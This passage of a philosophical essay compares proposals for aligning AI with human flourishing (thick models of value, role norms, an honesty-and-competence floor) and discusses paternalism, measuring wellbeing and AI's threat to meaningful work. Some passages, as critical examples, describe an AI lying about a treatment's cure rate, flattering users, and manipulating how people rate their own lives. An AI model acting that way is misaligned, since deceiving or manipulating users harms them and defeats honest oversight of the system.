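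*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the information that companies collect about their users. It describes how a user's desire for meaningful connection becomes an engagement score in a recommender system, then a count of daily users for the company, and finally a revenue figure for investors, with each number reflecting less of what the user wanted. Written principles can be too vague to help. For example, an instruction to be helpful doesn't determine whether a system should give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse, or explain the concepts without the answers.

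Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which record what people value and why. Such a model restricts what can count as a value, much as a grammar restricts what can count as a sentence, but doesn't dictate which values people hold. In one version, a value is something a person pays attention to when choosing, and not merely as a means to something else. Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant for help living healthily. If she cares more about feeling energetic and enjoying physical activity than about living as long as possible, the assistant might suggest a dance class before it suggests another blood test.

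Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues have tested this version. They asked people how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants wanted it to tell her not to have one because of what the Bible says. When an AI interviewer asked them to reflect, they turned out to care about whether she could consult mentors with more life experience, and whether her choice would fit her own faith and conscience. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by following one value instead of another in that situation, and the researchers combined these judgements into a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and the result were fair, even if their own value did not win. This shows that people can accept the method, but it doesn't show that the winning values are wise.

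Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ask for less than either proposal. They want each system to meet standards that suit its role and that the people it affects agree on. A tutoring system, for example, would follow the professional ethics of teaching. A general-purpose assistant would try to be a good assistant. It would not assume it knew what a person valued, and it would let her values develop without manipulating them. It might try to dissuade someone who wanted to hurt another person in anger, and it would refuse to do the harm itself. Agreement need not mean majority rule. When deciding what counts as harmful, for instance, designers might give most weight to the people the harm would affect.

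Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, doubt that agreement is enough, because people who accept bribery might agree on norms that permit it. They want AI to reflect people's aspirations instead of their flaws. People say they want accurate and honest systems, but they often give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. Kazeev and Phan therefore want a system to solve the user's problem as competently as possible while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. Within these fixed constraints, it could adapt to local values, such as how much people expect to rely on their families in old age.

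A system can weigh its goals against each other, but it must always keep to a constraint. Kazeev and Phan give no figures, but suppose a treatment cures 60% of the patients who complete it. If a system tells patients this, half of them complete the treatment and 30% recover. If it says that the treatment cures 90%, then 70% complete it and 42% recover. A system that weighed honesty against health might tell the lie, but one with honesty as a constraint may not, however many patients the lie would cure. It can still choose what to emphasise, as an honest doctor would.

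The aspirations in this proposal concern AI systems, not human lives. Kazeev and Phan measure an AI system's competence by the user's own goal, so a system that helped the grass counter find the best lawns in the city would count as competent.

### How the targets would treat three people

The table applies the four targets to three people: the grass counter; Bob, who came to love counting grass more than anything else after a system gave him lessons in it without deceiving him; and a nurse who loves her work but cannot decide whether to have a child. The entries are inferences, except for how a good assistant should treat hard choices, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues state directly.

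| Target | Grass counter | Bob | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | Helps him count, and suggests other activities if he has agreed to guidance | Treats his lost interests as a cost, so would avoid giving the lessons | Helps her think through the trade-offs |
| Thick models of value | Asks what he values in counting, and supports it | Asks whether his new value corrects anything in his old ones | Looks for a broader value that explains when each of her concerns matters most |
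| Norms for a role | Helps him count | Forbids the lessons if they were manipulative | Informs her without ranking the options |
| Competence within a floor | Helps him count accurately and legally | Permits the lessons if they were honest and served his goals | Gives accurate information and accepts either choice |

None of the targets clearly directs a system to stop the grass counter from counting. Even thick models would not exclude his hobby if he attends to the differences between blades for their own sake, because he then has a value in the form they require. Such a model would reveal more about him than a preference ranking does, but it would not show that his life lacked anything.

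The proposals differ more about Bob. His lessons involved no lies, so a rule against lying would not exclude them. Edelman and colleagues suggest that a new value may be an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in an old one. For example, a man who valued honesty and tact might come to value respect for the person he is talking to, which explains when each matters. Bob's love of grass does not seem to correct anything, but neither do plenty of good changes, such as falling in love with the piano. Flourishing gives a better reason to prefer piano lessons, if the designers are willing to say that music contributes more to a good life than grass does.

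All four targets handle the nurse's case better than a utility function does, since a utility function would have to give each of her options a score. The targets are also compatible with her work being worthwhile and with her being reasonably torn.

### Paternalism

A system that aims at someone's good may override her wishes for her own sake. Laukkonen and colleagues answer this worry by distinguishing guidance a person has authorised from goals someone else imposes on her. If a woman asks a system to keep her working on her novel, it is hardly paternalistic for the system to remind her to write.

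Consent becomes less clear when a person changes her mind. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If she then tells it to stop refusing, she has authorised two incompatible policies. Following her latest instruction would make the earlier one pointless, but following the earlier one would leave her unable to get out of an agreement she may have good reason to regret. Laukkonen and colleagues leave open when a system may resist what a person currently wants. A delay she chose in advance, such as a day's wait before the assistant drops the rule, would help with cravings but not with a lasting change of mind.

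Compulsion can also be self-defeating when the aim is to add meaning to someone's life. According to *Mattering That It's You* (2025), an activity is meaningful only if its value depends on central features of the person doing it, such as her ideals, personality and choices. Those features can't shape what she does if she has little say in it. Suppose a system made the grass counter give up his lawns and solve mathematical problems for a charity. The work would do some good, but on this account it would add little or no meaning to his life. Wolf would agree if the man did not care about the work. But neither argument rules out gentle persuasion. A system could slowly lead him to love mathematics, as a good teacher might.

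Kazeev and Phan treat deceptive paternalism as the counterpart of flattery because both deceive people, the first to improve their lives and the second to win their approval. Their floor forbids both. But a system can be paternalistic without lying, for example by openly refusing to help the grass counter find another lawn. Such a refusal satisfies all three of their constraints, and only the aim of competence counts against it.

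### Following people's own values

In *Well-Being Policy*, Haybron and Tiberius (2015) offer a way to avoid much of this paternalism without settling what well-being is. They argue that when governments try to promote well-being, respect for persons forbids them to assume any theory of it, whether subjectivist or objectivist. A government should promote what the people it serves regard as good for them, which may be pleasure for a hedonist and excellence for a follower of Aristotle. Haybron and Tiberius call this pragmatic subjectivism.

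Haybron and Tiberius distinguish the values that a person thinks bear on her well-being from her mere preferences. Dorsey's theory is similar, but it is about what a person's good is, while theirs is about what policy should promote. They can therefore allow that Kelley's Felicity benefits from her happy marriage even though she believes that nothing is good for her. But their approach gives a government little guidance about how to help her, since she has no such values to promote.

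Their argument was about public policy, but it applies naturally to AI. A company that serves people with many ideas of the good life seems to have no more right than a government to choose one for them. It may have less, because voters can't remove its managers. But users can usually leave a chatbot more easily than a country, so a company that openly sells guidance based on Aristotle or the Bible does not wrong anyone who chooses it.

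Pragmatic subjectivism lets an objectivist about well-being think that the grass counter is wasting his life and still want an assistant to help him count, as long as the counter believes counting is good for him. Pragmatic subjectivism is less helpful in Bob's case, because after his lessons he may sincerely believe that counting is good for him, and a system that follows his present values will treat the change as a success. To object to the lessons, the designers would have to give some weight to his earlier values or decide which ways of acquiring values are legitimate.

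Haybron and Tiberius base the policy of following people's values on respect, which can be a reason to follow someone's values even when they are a poor guide to that person's well-being. This answers another objection, that a policy-maker who treats people's values as a guide to their well-being must already be assuming something about well-being in order to think the guide reliable. The objection would be serious if the policy rested on reliability.

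### Measuring whether a life has improved

A system can respect a person's values without helping her live by them. Tests of whether AI supports flourishing mostly score answers to single questions. A chatbot could give excellent advice about friendship in such a test and still leave its regular users lonelier. Laukkonen and colleagues want researchers to follow users over time to see whether a system helps them grow or makes them dependent on it. Such studies are slow, so the team also suggests short-term signs, such as whether people feel more autonomous, competent and connected to others, and whether a user who gets help with a task can later do it alone.

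The last of these signs applies better to a student than to someone filling in a tax return, who may never want to learn accountancy. Whether reliance is bad for a person depends partly on what she would do with the time and effort it saves. A system that does her taxes may free an evening for her to work on her novel, but if it also writes the novel, she loses the activity she wanted the time for.

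Kazeev and Phan prefer to judge systems by results, because flattery can influence human raters but not results. This works well for a business plan, since the business either survives or fails. It works much less well for meaning, which researchers usually measure by asking people. The grass counter and Bob might both give their own lives the highest score, and a system could raise users' scores by convincing them that whatever they already do is deeply significant.

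Money would make this problem worse. Edelman and colleagues imagine intermediaries that negotiate for thousands of consumers and pay an AI company according to how much its product helps their lives go well by their own values. This would be a better incentive than payment per hour of attention, but it would also reward the company for influencing how people judge their own lives. Edelman and colleagues list finding measures that resist manipulation as an open problem.

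### Who defines the good

More than a billion people use AI systems each month, so a company that builds one idea of a good life into its model can spread that idea widely. AI companies already publish principles for their models. OpenAI first released its Model Spec in May 2024, and Anthropic issued a constitution of about eighty pages for its model Claude in January 2026. Laukkonen and colleagues describe both as going beyond prohibitions. A December 2025 update to the Model Spec added instructions to love humanity, be curious and be warm, and Anthropic's constitution relies on ethical reasoning and gives weight to being truly helpful. Laukkonen and colleagues want later versions to specify which parts of well-being a model should support and how it should balance conflicting ideas of the good life.

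Both companies have also consulted the public. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited about a thousand people to help draft principles with Anthropic. It organised a similar exercise for OpenAI in 2023, where participants worried about relying too much on AI. OpenAI later surveyed more than a thousand people around the world and changed parts of the Model Spec that respondents disagreed with. But it kept the final decision and rejected some of their other proposals as too risky, which may have been sensible.

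Laukkonen and colleagues would rather spread out the power to set AI systems' values. They imagine a market where people add their own values to a general model. A parent, for example, might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity. Communities could write their own versions, and members who disagreed could leave and start another. This would prevent one company from setting the values of every system. But people would choose packages according to their preferences, so an extremist could choose one that encouraged his extremism. And the parent, not the child, would choose the homeschooling package that helped shape the child's values.

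Kazeev and Phan think some values should not be open to trade in this way. When critics object that their floor reflects Western values, they reply that each part of it is judged by something other than popular opinion. Accuracy is judged by the facts, competence by results, honesty by what the system itself treats as likely, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably. They admit that choosing these benchmarks is itself part of a tradition.

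Even so, Kazeev and Phan's floor may be too low for their purpose. They do not want a system to endorse hitting children, and they cite a UNICEF estimate that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month. But parents may lawfully hit their children at home in more than 130 jurisdictions, and a system could help a parent do so without saying anything false. Kazeev and Phan can point to evidence that hitting children harms their development. That evidence counts against the practice only if the child's development matters as well as the parent's goal, and their four standards do not supply that judgement about what is good.

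### When help removes meaning

An AI system could do too much for a person even if it knew exactly what was good for her and never manipulated her. If a woman asks for help with her novel and the system writes it overnight, she has not written it herself. In Wolf's terms, the system has removed her opportunity to engage actively with something she loves. It could have avoided this by asking why she wanted a novel and then commenting on her drafts instead.

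This opportunity is harder to preserve at work, where an employer usually cares more about the result than about who produces it. John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argued in 2021 that automation can create "achievement gaps". On their view, a person achieves something when she voluntarily puts effort into a valuable result and plays an important part in bringing it about. Someone who spends her day approving a system's decisions may contribute to excellent results without achieving much herself. But AI can also take over tedious work or help people do things they could not do alone. A doctor who uses AI to write her notes, for example, may have more time for her patients.

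An example from *Mattering That It's You* suggests that even useful and interesting work can lack meaning. Allison has to spend a year of national service coding an app that speeds up applications for subsidised housing. The work is challenging, and she believes in its value. But the year feels rather empty to her, because she did not choose the work, must follow detailed instructions, and knows another participant could have produced much the same app. Lizzie, by contrast, is a singer who tours bars and coffeehouses with songs about her own life. After a concert, a woman tells her that one of them has become her break-up anthem.

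The example helps show which activities AI threatens most, though it isn't about AI. A system that can write code makes Allison even easier to replace. It could also write a break-up song, perhaps a better one than Lizzie's, but that song would not express Lizzie's experience. Her music could keep its particular value, though she would still need people to listen to it. Comforting a friend could also keep its value, because it matters a great deal who does it.

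Many philosophers and economists reply that people can find meaning outside work. *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (Scripter, 2026) examines several versions of this reply. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh points out that many of the activities people find most meaningful are not work. Danaher adds that jobs often involve rigid hierarchies and little freedom, so people might find more meaning without them, through activities such as volunteering or hobbies. The economist Daniel Susskind thinks work matters so much to people partly because they spend so much of their lives doing it. If they grew up in a society without jobs, they would probably care about other things.

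Scripter accepts that work and meaning are not necessarily linked, but he denies that this will console people who lose their jobs in the near future. One reason is that in a society that treats a steady job as a sign of worth, people without one may come to see themselves as failures, and they lose the organisations through which they contributed to other people's lives. He cites Anne Case and Angus Deaton, who argue in their work on "deaths of despair" in the United States that when working-class jobs disappeared, marriages, communities and self-respect suffered too, and that these losses contributed more to despair than the loss of money did.

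The other reason is the person's own history. A truck driver may have built his friendships, habits and sense of himself around life on the road. If self-driving trucks replace him, volunteering might be just as worthwhile in general, but he has no history with it and can't just decide to care about it as much. Scripter draws here on theories like Svensson's, on which meaning depends on the desires and projects that make someone who she is. Scripter thinks some people will eventually build new identities, but others may never recover from the loss.

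This account of the transition is convincing, and it exposes a weakness in the view that any equally good activity can replace a lost job. But it gives much less reason to fear a world in which nobody has ever worked for a living. Susskind could accept everything Scripter says about the truck driver and still expect the man's grandchildren to live meaningful lives without jobs.

They might face a different problem if AI also takes over much of what people now do outside work. As Scripter notes, Danaher and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Deep Utopia* (2024), consider such a future. Bostrom also considers the possibility that new desires, ambitious projects or competition for status will keep people working indefinitely. If that doesn't happen, a volunteer at a food bank might find that no one needs her, and an amateur astronomer might find that AI has already discovered everything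 he could hope to. Hobbies and volunteering could then lose some of their meaning for the same reason that jobs did.

How much meaning would remain depends on which theory of meaning is true. On Stevenson's theory, lives gain meaning only by making others better off, so people could gain little meaning if machines met every need. Kauppinen would also expect a loss, because he thinks a goal adds more meaning when others could not easily replace the person pursuing it. People could still love their families and friends, which Wolf would count as a source of meaning. On Frankfurt's theory, no meaning need be lost as long as people keep caring about things. Danaher suggests that people could turn to games, which have trivial goals but demand skill and effort. Wolf's remarks about basketball give this suggestion some support, since people can build valuable skills and friendships around a pointless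 goal.

The defender of preferences expects AI systems that serve people's wants to leave them some worthwhile work. A personal assistant can let a woman write her novel herself, but it can't stop her employer from giving her job to another system, even if every assistant does what its user wants. This is why Edelman and colleagues want to change institutions along with AI systems, for example by taxing economic activity more heavily when it does little for people. Governments would then have to decide which work to protect for the sake of those who do it. They could reasonably protect a craft that people love, but it would be wrong to delay a cure so that a human scientist could have the satisfaction of finding it.
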